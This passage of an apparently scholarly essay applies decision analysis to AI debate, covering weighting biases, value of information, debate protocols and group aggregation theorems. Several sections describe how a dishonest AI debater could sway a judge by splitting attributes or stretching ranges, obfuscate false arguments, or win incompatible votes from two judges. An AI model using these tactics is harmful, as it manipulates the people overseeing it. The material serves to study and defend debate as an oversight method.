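Suppose an analyst replaces "patients injured" with two attributes, injuries from the wrong drug and injuries from the wrong dose. Each covers half the original range, from 10 injuries a year under the present rules to 60 at worst. If the regulator weights all three attributes equally, safety now has a total weight of 2/3. The score for approval falls to 51, the score for the present rules rises to 67, and the decision reverses. Approval would now win only if p were below 0.09.

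The regulator's earlier answers show that this is a mistake. It said preventing 100 injuries was worth as much as cutting the wait by eight days, so preventing 50 should be worth half as much, and each kind of injury should have a weight of 1/4. Splitting an attribute narrows the range of each part, so a person who ignores ranges will give the parts too much weight. Marttunen and colleagues mention this link between the two effects.

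In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives described using three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail. The effect appeared with several weighting techniques, but it was somewhat smaller with those that derived weights from judgments of whole options. Weber and colleagues think that people notice and remember an objective more easily when they see its parts. All five splitting experiments that Marttunen and colleagues reviewed found differences between split and unsplit weights.

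Those results don't apply equally to everyone. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that the earlier studies drew conclusions about individuals from group averages, which may not describe anyone in the group. Averages also tend towards equal weights, so the number of attributes matters more when an analyst combines many people's answers. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* found in a new experiment that splitting an attribute raised its weight for some people and lowered it for others. One reason is that people's numbers often reflect little more than a ranking. Someone who gives three attributes 100, 90 and 80 points may mean only first, second and third. Adding a fourth attribute at 70 then takes weight from the others, whatever the new attribute covers.

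### Whether training helps

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (2000), in *There is Hope in Attribute Weighting*, were surprised that nobody had reported these biases in real applications, and suspected that analysts had ignored them. Their experiments suggested that people who learn how the method works show less bias, but Pöyhönen calls the evidence very preliminary because the groups were small.

Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, ran a stronger test in a real case about regulating a lake and river system. They trained local residents, whose values the analysis was meant to represent, and university students, then had both groups weight attributes in several different structures. Most of the students avoided the splitting bias, but this may not mean much because, as Marttunen and colleagues recount, some of them treated the task as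 an arithmetic exercise in keeping the bias small. Nearly all the residents showed the bias. The total weight they gave an objective grew in proportion to the number of its parts, an effect as large as the one in the regulator's example.

Another remedy is to weight the main objectives first and then divide each weight among the parts. The regulator would give safety and access half the weight each, then divide safety's half between wrong drugs and wrong doses. Splitting safety into parts could then no longer change its total weight. Marttunen and colleagues collected 61 environmental and energy cases, most of which used this approach, and in those they found a bias in the opposite direction. In 71 per cent of 103 sets of weights, objectives in the smallest group had a higher average weight than those in the largest. In about a third of the sets, the groups had roughly equal totals regardless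 of how many objectives they contained.

Small groups might have contained more important objectives, and Marttunen and colleagues had no way to find out what the participants thought. Even so, if the safety group gains a concern it didn't cover before, such as theft of patients' records, its weight should rise, and someone who has already settled on half for safety may not think to raise it. The analyst has to ask whether a new item divides an existing objective or adds something to it, because they can't tell from the number of items.

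### What a debater could do with this

An AI debater could use either effect without making a false statement. Suppose the agent that favors approval mentions the option of approving the system without error reports, describes the 220 injuries it might cause, and agrees that nobody should choose it. A judge who keeps the weight on safety at 1/2 will then see 60 injuries as a minor problem, and approval's lead will more than triple. Suppose instead that the agent that favors the present rules discusses wrong drugs and wrong doses as separate dangers, each with its own evidence. A judge who gives each danger the same weight as access will switch from approval to the present rules.

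Each agent can copy the other's method. The opponent of approval could double the range of access by mentioning a rule that requires a hospital visit for every renewal, which would lengthen the wait by as much as approval could shorten it. If only the access range had changed and the judge kept the same weights, the present rules would win by 75 to 63.5. If both ranges had doubled, equal weights would be correct again, and approval would win when p is below 0.375, as before. The agent that favors approval could divide access into the wait for patients in cities and the wait for patients in the country, and four equal weights would restore the balance.

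This balance depends on both agents finding equally good ways to split their attributes. A medicine can hurt someone in many distinct ways, but there are fewer obvious ways to divide up a wait. A judge could also have to weight a dozen items, most of which entered the debate because they helped one side. Nobody tried to influence the answers in the experiments on weights, so the results don't show how strongly a judge would react to an agent that did, though the residents at the lake showed the full splitting effect without anyone arguing.

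### Keeping the weights steady

The simplest defence is to fix the range of every attribute before the debate starts. If the regulator sets the safety scale at 0 to 300 injuries, an agent can describe an option with 220 without changing any score or weight. Monat calls this a global scale, whereas a local scale runs from the worst to the best of the current options. In one of his experiments, 42 people at an American university chose among three cars. The middle car had better fuel economy and style than the cheapest and equal performance, and it cost $100 more, on a price of about $23,000. Six people's weights ranked the cheapest car above it when they used swing weights on local scales, but nobody's did with ordinary importance weights on fixed scales. In a similar experiment with televisions, the error rate was 23 per cent on local scales and zero on fixed ones.

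Monat designed these choices to expose the weakness of local scales. An experiment with electric guitars, where few people gave price a high weight, showed almost no difference. He also doubts that analysts should use swing weights with global scales, because he thinks this counts the range twice. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's rule suggests they should, since a weight has to match whatever range the scores use. General importance weights will be right only if people happen to have the scale's range in mind. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on people's intuitive ranges were no better than others, although Monat replies that those ranges were local. For the regulator, fixing the scale and then asking about swings on it seems safer.

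Fixing the list of objectives protects against splitting in the same way. Hämäläinen and Alaja recommend a balanced structure, in which no objective appears in much more detail than the others. But a closed list would be risky because people forget many of the objectives they care about. A debater should be able to propose an addition, but the judge should first decide whether it is already part of a listed objective. For example, "wrong doses" would get no weight of its own because it is part of patient injuries, but "theft of records" might deserve some.

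Eliciting weights by several methods shows how much they depend on the way the question is asked. Pöyhönen found that people tend to adjust their numbers in even steps from whatever number the method starts with. Someone who starts by giving the least important of four attributes 10 points might answer 10, 20, 40 and 70. If told to start by giving the most important attribute 100, the same person might answer 100, 90, 80 and 70. The ranking is identical, but the top attribute gets half the weight in the first case and 29 per cent in the second. A judge who gave both answers would know that neither set of weights was precise.

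Formulas can correct some of the error afterwards. The range rule is exact if the analyst knows how much the range has grown and the original weight was sound. Correcting for splitting requires a model of how people go wrong. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, Jacobi and Hobbs (2007) assume that people start from equal weights and adjust too little towards what they really think. To estimate the size of the error, Jacobi and Hobbs asked employees of an electric utility to weight the same attributes twice, once in groups and once all together.

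A simplified version of their idea shows how a correction could work. Let *a* be the pull towards equal weights, so that:

stated weight = a × (equal share) + (1 − a) × (true weight)

Suppose a judge gives safety a weight of 0.50 when it is one of two attributes, and a total of 0.56 when it is split into two of three. The equal share rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and the stated weight rises by 0.06, so *a*, the pull toward equal weights, is 0.06 / (1/6) = 0.36. Solving for the true weight gives 0.50. Without the correction, the present rules would have won by 56 to 54.3. In this model, a pull of just over 0.28 is enough to reverse the regulator's decision.

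Jacobi and Hobbs found that their data fitted the assumption. It can't be right for everyone, since splitting an attribute lowers its weight for some people. A correction based on the typical person would make those people's weights worse. Estimating *a* separately for each judge avoids this, but it means asking every question at least twice.

### Whether there is a true weight to find

These corrections assume that the judge has a true weight and states it badly. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued instead that people often have no ready-made preference and build one in response to the question. In a well-known example, many people choose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, then ask a higher price to sell the bet they turned down. If weights work like this, splitting safety in two doesn't distort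 the regulator's weight, because the regulator had none until the analyst asked for it. Marttunen and colleagues partly agree, since they accept that when two methods give different weights, nobody can tell which reflects the person's real opinion.

Some evidence on ranges suggests that values are more stable. Monat describes six experiments by Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron, and in five of them the range had no effect on people's weights. Beattie and Baron saw this as support for "true weights" that stay the same in every context. Someone who always puts safety first may hold a firm conviction, but it is too general to use in the formula, which requires a specific comparison between 100 injuries and eight days of waiting. So people may have stable values and still have to construct the particular number.

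When a person's weights are inconsistent, Pöyhönen wants the analyst to keep asking, using several methods and dividing an attribute to see how the weights change, and then to show the person any contradictions and let the person resolve them. This fits Phillips's defence of such numbers as useful building blocks. The analyst is looking for a weight that the person still accepts after seeing what it implies, such as the 100 injuries that equal weights would trade for shorter waits, so the person doesn't need to have had a weight in mind beforehand. But an analyst could lead someone to consistent weights that a different analyst would not have produced, and Pöyhönen admits that nobody yet knows whether a skilled facilitator is enough to prevent the biases.

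Often the regulator doesn't need a single weight. If different methods put its weight on safety between 0.35 and 0.5, approval is the better choice across that range, and the regulator doesn't have to resolve the disagreement. If they put it between 0.5 and 0.6, the range includes the 0.547 threshold, and the regulator hasn't yet decided how much safety matters to it. More evidence about the error rate might still settle the choice, but a more precise weighting formula would not.

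A debate is a poor place to construct a weight, because each agent gains from a particular answer. A neutral analyst could ask the judge the swing questions before the debate and again afterward, using the same ranges. The judge might have good reasons for a change, such as learning that most of the people who wait longest are too ill to travel. If the judge can't give a reason for raising the weight on safety from 0.5 to 0.6, the analyst can check whether the agents divided safety into more parts during the debate.

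## Choosing which factual disputes are worth debating

Two agents debating the prescription system could argue about its error rate, the number of patients a good system would still injure, the length of the wait, and what pharmacists notice. A judge has time for only some of this, and many of the answers would leave the decision unchanged. A factual crux is a disputed factual question whose answer would change which option is best. Decision analysts look for cruxes with sensitivity analysis, which shows how far an input must move before the choice changes. They then calculate the value of information, the gain in expected utility from learning something before choosing.

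### Changing one input at a time

One-way sensitivity analysis varies one input across its plausible range while every other input stays at its best estimate. Threshold analysis finds the input value at which a different option becomes best. The table shows both analyses for the regulator, using invented ranges.

| Input | Best estimate | Plausible range | Threshold | Approval's lead across the range |
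|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a high error rate | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.375 | 14 to −10 |
| Utility of approval with a low error rate | 80 | 78 to 82 | 71.4 | 4.6 to 7.4 |
| Weight on safety | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.547 | 18.8 to −6.8 |

Analysts often draw the last column as horizontal bars with the longest at the top, and call the result a tornado diagram.

The regulator gains nothing by resolving the dispute in the second row, because approval leads by at least 4.6 points whichever side is right. Yet this dispute could easily cause the angriest argument at the hearing. On the regulator's scales, a utility between 78 and 82 means that a system with a low error rate would injure between 56 and 64 patients a year, and each side might have its own studies and bereaved families.

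Varying inputs one at a time can miss combinations that change the decision. If the probability of a high error rate is 0.35, approval still has the higher expected utility, 52 to 50. The same is true if the utility of a successful approval is 74, at 51.8 to 50. If both changes are made together, approval has the lower expected utility, 48.1 to 50.

A more basic problem is that an input can cross its threshold when little is at stake. Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, object that the usual measures reflect only how likely the decision is to change, not how much better the new decision would be. The difference is often small. They recommend measuring sensitivity by the value of information instead.

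### What a certain answer is worth

The decision analyst Ronald Howard set out the calculation in *Information Value Theory* (1966). He imagined a clairvoyant who reveals the true state of the world before the decision maker has to choose. The value of perfect information is the difference between the expected utility with the clairvoyant's help and without it:

value of perfect information = Σ p(s) × max u(a, s) − max EU(a)

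Each maximum is over the options *a*, and the sum is over the states *s*. The decision maker can choose a different option for each state in the first term but must choose a single option for all states in the second.

A regulator who knew the error rate would approve the system if the rate was low, for a utility of 80, and keep the present rules if it was high, for a utility of 50. If it will learn the rate before deciding, its expected utility is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 71. Without that information, it would approve the system and expect 56, so settling the error rate for certain is worth 15 points. On the regulator's scales, preventing 100 injuries a year is worth 50 points, so settling the rate is worth as much as preventing 30 injuries a year.

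Felli and Hazen (1999), in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, point out that this value is also the probability that the answer changes the decision, multiplied by the average gain when it does. For the error rate, that is 0.3 × 50 = 15. In Ruth's dispute about how many errors doctors catch, if the safety score of a system with a low error rate is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, approval is worth either 49 or 63. The answer then has a 50 per cent chance of changing the decision, but the regulator gains only one point when it does, so the answer is worth 0.5. Settling Ruth's dispute is therefore worth a thirtieth as much as settling the error rate, even though it is more likely to change the decision.

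People who disagree about the decision can still agree about what to investigate. Farah puts the probability of a high error rate at 0.3 and would approve the system, while Martin puts it at 0.5 and would keep the present rules. For Martin, finding out for certain whether the error rate is high has a 50 per cent chance of revealing that approval is better by 30 points, so it is worth 15 points to him, as it is to Farah.

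Felli and Hazen tested their measure on a published analysis of treatments for a throat cancer. The best option was surgery followed by radiation, with an expected 108 quality-adjusted weeks of survival. The original analysts had varied several inputs and judged the decision sensitive to five of them. Felli and Hazen gave the uncertain inputs probability distributions and simulated the results. Perfect information about any one of the five was worth less than 1.2 per cent of the 108 weeks, or about nine days. The single input most worth learning about was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation alone, which the original analysts had not reported varying. Felli and Hazen had to infer the distributions from the plausible ranges and informal comments in the original paper, so the exact figures are uncertain.

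### A verdict that may be wrong

No debate is a clairvoyant. The value of imperfect information has the same form, but the decision maker learns a verdict *v* and not the true state:

value of imperfect information = Σ P(v) × max EU(a | v) − max EU(a)

Here EU(a | v) is the expected utility of option *a* after the decision maker updates the probabilities on verdict *v*. Suppose the agents debate whether the error rate is high or low, and the judge is right with probability *q* in either case. By Bayes' rule, a verdict of "high" raises the probability of a high rate from 0.3 to 0.3q / (0.3q + 0.7(1 − q)).

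| Chance that the verdict is right | Probability of a high rate after "high" | Value of the debate |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.34 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.39 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 0.63 | 7.8 |
| 90% | 0.79 | 11.4 |
| 100% | 1 | 15 |

If the judge is 80 per cent accurate, a level debate judges have reached in some experiments but not others, the debate is worth about half as much as knowing the truth. Below about 58 per cent accuracy it is worth nothing, because even a verdict of "high" leaves the probability under 0.375 and the regulator still approves. A regulator that followed such a verdict anyway would do worse than if it had never held the debate, and one that followed a coin toss would do three points worse.

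The overall share of correct verdicts can mislead. In this case, a judge who always says "low" is right 70 per cent of the time, but the verdict is worthless because everyone knows it in advance. A judge who is right 70 per cent of the time whichever answer is true provides 4.2 points. Measuring debate accuracy for this purpose therefore requires separate figures for cases where the rate is high and cases where it is low.

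Repeating the debate helps only if the errors are independent. Taking the majority verdict of three independent debates would raise accuracy from 80 to 89.6 per cent and the value from 7.8 to 11.3. But if all three judges have the same prejudice about machines and medicine, the second and third debates add little.

### How the weights select the cruxes

These values assume equal weights on safety and access. If *w* is the weight on safety, the present rules are worth 100*w* and approval with a low error rate is worth 100 − 40*w*. If *w* is above about 0.71, the present rules are better even if the error rate is certain to be low, so no finding about the error rate can change the choice.

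| Weight on safety | Best option without more information | Value of settling the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Approve | 6 |
| 0.5 | Approve | 15 |
| 0.6 | Keep the present rules | 11.2 |
| 0.7 | Keep the present rules | 1.4 |
| 0.75 | Keep the present rules | 0 |

(A point means something slightly different under each set of weights, so the last column is a guide to where information stops mattering, not to who should pay most for it.)

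Changing the weights can also create a crux. At a weight of 0.54, approval leads by less than one point, and the dispute about whether a good system injures 56 or 64 patients starts to affect the decision. If the two figures are equally likely, settling the dispute is worth about 0.3 points. Daniel, who gives a weight of 0.2 to having a human decide, would gain 2.8 points from learning the error rate. If he raised that weight above about 0.23 and split the remaining weight equally, he would gain nothing from learning it.

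A judge therefore needs at least rough weights on values before listing the factual cruxes. For example, a judge who is sure only that safety deserves a weight below 0.7 already knows that the error rate is worth some debate. But if an agent pushes the judge's weight above 0.71, that debate becomes irrelevant.

### False claims that neither debater can find

A debate about a well-chosen question can still end in an unsound verdict. In the recursive form of AI debate, one agent supports its answer with several subclaims, the other picks one to challenge, and they repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check. In 2020 Beth Barnes described a weakness of this method called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest agent can break an easy question into hard subclaims, at least one of them false, so that nobody can tell where the mistake is.

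*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates obfuscation with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. A dishonest agent can still assert that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and claim that no range contains a factor. Both agents know that the argument contains a false claim, but the honest agent loses because it doesn't know which range to challenge.

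In prover-estimator debate, the prover states subclaims and the estimator gives the probability that each is true, without having to find the mistake. The prover then chooses a subclaim to pursue and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither agent can tell which, the estimator can give each a 10 per cent chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is wrong by only 0.1. If the prover does the same one level down, the error shrinks to about 0.01, and it has almost nothing to win.

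The rewards depend on whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose the estimator gives a probability of 0.6 to the claim that the prescription system has a low error rate, and the prover says this is too low. The prover offers supporting subclaims, and the estimator's probabilities for those imply 0.9 for the original claim. The prover then gains 0.3 on average, multiplied by a factor for the round, and the estimator loses the same amount. If the subclaims had implied only 0.5, the prover would have lost 0.1 on average, multiplied by the same factor. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces the estimator's new probabilities. The factor grows each round, so an honest prover that eventually exposes a bad estimate gains more than it lost in earlier rounds.

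An honest prover can rely on this only if the argument is stable. An argument has a stability constant ρ if, whenever each subclaim's probability of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's is at most ρ × ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a prover who can answer every subclaim correctly and has a stable argument can secure a positive expected payoff against any estimator. They also prove that for every dishonest prover, some estimator using comparable computing effort keeps the prover's average payoff low. The second guarantee holds for unstable arguments too, so the protocol rejects some true conclusions to avoid accepting false ones.

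The first version of the theorem mistakenly defined stability by conditional probabilities. The corrected version of July 2026 uses each subclaim's overall probability instead. The corrected protocol still has a practical limit, because the estimator's effort grows roughly eightfold with each additional subclaim at a given step, so ten subclaims multiply it by about a billion.

### Objecting that an argument is too sensitive

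Those three researchers and Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). One agent, Alice, again breaks her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Her opponent, Bob, wins at once if he can show that her argument is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims. Otherwise he draws a subclaim at random, using probabilities from a formula, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

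One example is a claim that everyone will accept if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers do. If her conclusion is false, she must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those on her list. Bob then has at least a 25 per cent chance of catching such a paper by picking one from her list at random. Now suppose she says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim. A single bad paper would overturn the majority, so Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, he can instead object to the argument itself.

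The measure of sensitivity, fractional block sensitivity, gives each subclaim a weight. Any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1, and the sensitivity ρ is the smallest total weight over all the subclaims that meets this condition. If 66 of 99 papers support Alice, it takes 17 errors to reverse the majority, so each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If 50 of 99 support her, one error is enough, so each of the 50 gets a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. Bob samples subclaims in proportion to their weights, which gives him at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one whenever the conclusion is false. He can do this without knowing which subclaims are wrong, as long as he understands how the argument fits together.

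Over *d* levels of subclaims, a false answer therefore loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. If ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions give a 95 per cent chance of catching the lie. Checking every claim at the bottom of a three-level tree with 99 branches at each step would take nearly a million checks. If Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim and has an argument within the limit, she always wins.

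These guarantees apply to each individual question, whereas prover-estimator debate is sound only on average over many questions. Honesty is each agent's best strategy, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on the same tree of claims if it can only ask for human judgments and cannot see how people arrive at them.

The restriction excludes some good arguments. A mathematical proof with 100 necessary steps has a ρ of 100, since an error in any step invalidates it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might leave such steps to proof-checking software and keep debate for less formal evidence. Li and colleagues defend the restriction for human judgments, arguing that one should distrust a conclusion that depends on many uncertain judgments all being exactly right.

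This kind of sensitivity concerns whether a conclusion survives errors in its support, while the value of information concerns whether an answer would change a choice. An argument can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose an agent argues that the prescription system is safe because it is safe for each of 20 groups of patients. An error about any group would overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 20, even if the regulator has already decided. If the agent relies on the error rate alone, ρ is 1, because the opponent knows exactly what to challenge, even though the whole decision depends on that rate. And two thirds of the studies might show that a good system injures 56 patients rather than 64, which would be a robust finding but would not change the regulator's decision.

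Both sets of theorems assume that the judge is right about the claims that finally reach them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens in training when some verdicts are wrong. It assumes that the debaters don't know the judge's standard and have to learn it from the verdicts. The paper constructs problems that debaters can learn with at most *d* mistakes if the judge never errs. If the judge errs *k* times, the number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to *d* × *k*. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the rate of mistakes can eventually fall to the rate of wrong labels, but here it can stay many times higher than the rate of wrong verdicts. These problems are worst cases, chosen to prove a limit, but they suggest that verdicts accurate enough to help the regulator might still be too inaccurate to train the agents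 well.

### Whether the calculations change what people study

Research funding committees have tried value-of-information analysis, and their experience suggests how a judge might react to it. *Value of information analysis* (Keisler, Chu and colleagues, 2014) reviews applications published between 1990 and 2011, but publication doesn't mean that an analysis influenced anyone. Minelli and Baio (2015) complain in *Value of Information* that funders mostly set priorities by consensus among experts and other interested parties, which special interests can distort.

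SWOG, an American cancer research network, tried the method on real proposals. *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review* (Carlson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) estimated the value of nine proposed trials. The network's executive committee scored each proposal from 1 (best) to 5, saw the estimate, and scored it again. The average score changed for eight of the nine, and the ranking changed significantly, but no recommendation changed from approval to rejection or the reverse. The trial with by far the highest estimate, $16.4 billion, had the worst initial score, and its score did not change.

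Seven of the eight changes were for the worse, including those for two trials with positive estimates. Carlson and colleagues found no significant relation between the estimates and the changes, some of which may just reflect a second look. In the final survey, 42 per cent of the members who replied wanted to add the analysis to their reviews, 41 per cent were neutral and 17 per cent were opposed. An earlier British pilot had even less effect. According to Carlson and colleagues, the committees found the results interesting but made the same decisions.

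The SWOG project also shows that values determine what is worth studying. Five of the nine trials had a negative estimated value, often because the drugs would cost more than their expected health benefits were worth at $150,000 per year of healthy life. Investigators protested that drug prices were outside their control. The team added a second estimate that excluded treatment costs, and all nine trials then had a positive value.

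Even so, research bodies may need a rule of this kind to decide when to stop studying a question. *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2* (2026) advises researchers who test ways of running clinical trials, such as methods of recruiting patients. The evidence is so thin that the guidance's five existing criteria would rarely have led anyone to decide against another study, so the update adds a sixth based on the value of information. A debate judge who asks only whether a point is still uncertain will likewise rarely find a reason to end the debate. Debate is also not always the best way to resolve an uncertainty worth resolving. On the Bridge River in British Columbia, for example, planners tested different water flows to learn how the fish would respond.

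### Uncertainties missing from the list

An analyst can calculate the value of information only for uncertainties in the model. In the throat cancer case, the published decision tree at least included the most valuable input, but the regulator's model might omit its most important uncertainty. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance, whatever the error rate, that clinics lay off the staff who handle renewals and the system then breaks down, leaving patients with the worst outcome on both attributes. The two-attribute table does not include this possibility, which would shrink approval's lead from 6 points to 0.4. Learning in advance whether it would happen would be worth 5 points.

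Leaving out options distorts the results too. Suppose the regulator could let the system renew most medicines but require a doctor for the riskiest ones, with a utility of 70 if the error rate is low and 45 if it is high. This option has an expected utility of 62.5, better than either of the others. Adding it reduces the value of settling the error rate from 15 to 8.5, and the value of a debate that is right 80 per cent of the time from 7.8 to 2.9.

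Calculating the value of information requires a starting probability, but SWOG's experts had trouble saying how uncertain they were about the treatments. The team had to design a survey for them and, as an alternative, use the network's past success rates.

Opposed agents could help to complete the list, since an agent that is losing on the listed disputes has a reason to raise one that nobody has considered. It also has a reason to raise dozens, so the judge can ask for a probability and a utility for each. If the chance of a breakdown were 1 per cent instead of 10, learning about it would be worth only 0.5 points, and the judge could reasonably skip that debate. But the agent that wants the judge to take the breakdown seriously will suggest 10 per cent and its opponent will suggest 1, so the judge needs a probability from someone with no stake in the answer before deciding whether to debate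 the question.

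## Combining the probabilities and values of different people

The regulator has so far used one probability and one set of utilities. A public decision involves many people, who disagree about both the error rate and the value of each outcome. A group can combine its members' probabilities and utilities into a decision in two ways, which sometimes lead to opposite choices.

### Two routes from the same numbers

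One way to combine different people's probabilities and values is to merge everyone's beliefs into a single probability and everyone's values into a single utility for each outcome, then calculate expected utility once. The other is to let each person calculate expected utilities from their own numbers, then combine the results by averaging or voting.

Suppose Nora and Paul have to decide for the regulator. Nora has the utilities from the original example and puts the probability of a high error rate at 0.1. Paul puts it at 0.8, and he wants the system to fail in public because he thinks a scandal would keep AI out of medicine.

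| | Probability of a high rate | Utility of approval, low rate | Utility of approval, high rate | Expected utility of approval | Present rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 0.1 | 80 | 0 | 72 | 50 |
| Paul | 0.8 | 0 | 80 | 64 | 50 |
| Average of their inputs | 0.45 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 50 |

If the two people calculate their expected utilities separately and then vote, both vote to approve the system. Averaging their expected utilities also favors approval, by 68 to 50. But if they average their probabilities and utilities first, approval is worth only 40, and they keep the present rules, which neither of them wants. Giving more weight to the better forecaster's probabilities wouldn't help, because when the two sets of utilities are weighted equally, approval is worth 40 at any probability.

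A panel of judges in an AI debate could agree in the same way. If the judges vote only on who won, the agent defending approval can win Nora's vote by arguing that the system is safe and Paul's by letting him believe that it isn't. The vote would not show that the two judges had accepted incompatible claims.

Averaging the inputs violates the ex ante Pareto principle, under which a group should prefer an option if every member prefers it by their own beliefs and values. Averaging expected utilities satisfies the principle but makes the group inconsistent. Suppose an audit is about to reveal the true error rate. Nora and Paul will then agree on the facts, and approval will have an average utility of 40 whether the rate is high or low, so they will keep the present rules either way. Yet before the audit they favor approval, and they would even vote to cancel the audit, since each expects approval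 to go well and knows that the audit would leave them with a utility of 50. Free information never lowers the expected utility of a single person who maximizes it, but this audit lowers the pair's average expected utility by 18 points.

### What the impossibility theorems assume

Changing the averaging method would not remove the conflict. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) assume that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on their values. They also assume that the group adopts any belief all its members share, and that it never chooses an option when everyone prefers another available one. They prove that the group's beliefs must then always be those of one particular member.

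Nora and Paul's case shows the idea behind the proof. At the average probability of 0.45, approval is worth 44 by Nora's utilities and 36 by Paul's. Any weighted average of their utilities gives it between 36 and 44, so no choice of weights can make the group approve. The group's belief depends only on the members' beliefs, so it stays the same when their values change. For any other group belief strictly between 0.1 and 0.8, we can therefore choose values for which both people favor approval at their own probabilities but would oppose it at the group's. A belief outside that range is easier to rule out, because two people with the same values could agree on a choice that the group would reverse. The group's belief must therefore match Nora's or Paul's exactly. The rest of the proof shows that the group has to follow the same person every time.

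In 1989 Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish dropped the assumption that the group combines beliefs and values separately. They considered two people who have different probabilities and utilities but agree that at least one outcome is better than another. The only expected-utility preferences that respect everything the two agree on are those of one person or the other, so no real compromise exists. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* extends the analysis to people who value a prize differently in different states, and the conditions for a compromise remain very restrictive.

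In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995), the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin proved a version for any number of people within Savage's framework. He assumed that the group and all its members satisfy Savage's axioms, and added a technical condition, which roughly means that nobody's beliefs or values are just a mixture of the others'. If the group must share any strict preference that everyone holds, then its probabilities or its utilities have to be those of a single member. A stronger form of the Pareto principle also requires the group to prefer an option that some members prefer and nobody opposes, and no group preferences can meet all of these conditions.

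A short calculation shows where the trouble comes from. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if everyone agrees on the probabilities, a group that maximizes expected utility and respects unanimity must use a weighted sum of its members' utilities. By a similar argument, when probabilities differ, the group's score for an option has to be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. If Nora and Paul have equal weights, each person's utility in each state counts for half of that person's probability for the state:

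| | Low error rate | High error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of Nora's utility | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Influence of Paul's utility | 0.10 | 0.40 |

A group that maximizes expected utility has one probability for each state and one weight for each person, so every entry should be the product of the two, and Nora's influence should be the same multiple of Paul's in both columns. But her influence is 4.5 times his when the rate is low and one eighth of his when the rate is high. Changing the weights multiplies both ratios by the same factor, so the ratios can match only if Nora and Paul hold the same beliefs or one of them has no weight. If Nora and Paul had the same utilities, only the column totals would matter, and the group could use the average probability.

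Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon showed in 2016 that a group can somewhat more easily give weight to all its members when they hold ranges of probabilities and prefer an option only if it is at least as good across their whole range. If Nora's range is 0.1 to 0.35 and Paul's is 0.3 to 0.8, the group can give weight to both, provided its own range lies within their overlap, 0.3 to 0.35. If the ranges don't overlap, the group must give at least one person no weight.

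Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, lets people regard some probabilities as more plausible than others. He proves that a group can respect everyone's preferences only if its members share a most plausible probability. If Nora's most plausible figure is 0.30 and Paul's is 0.31, the group must ignore one of them, even if each finds the other's figure almost as plausible. The theorem assumes that for each person there are two outcomes that matter only to that person.

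### Agreement for opposite reasons

These theorems are alarming only if a group should always respect unanimous preferences. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, denies that it should. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its richer neighbor. Some dislike the traditional way of life and expect the bridge to end it. The rest love that way of life and expect the bridge to add a little convenience without changing it. Mongin calls this agreement spurious unanimity and argues that it gives an international organization no reason to build the bridge, because an outside observer has to rely on people's reasons, and here those reasons conflict.

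Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85 per cent sure of winning. Both therefore want to fight, although they could not both want to if they shared the same belief about who would win. The average of their utilities for a duel is −2, whoever wins. Gilboa and colleagues say this shows only that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, not that the duel should be forbidden.

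They propose a weaker condition, restricted Pareto, which requires the group to be indifferent between two lotteries if all its members are. An option counts as a lottery only if everyone agrees on the probability of each of its outcomes. The condition therefore doesn't apply to approval, because Nora and Paul disagree about how likely it is to produce each outcome.

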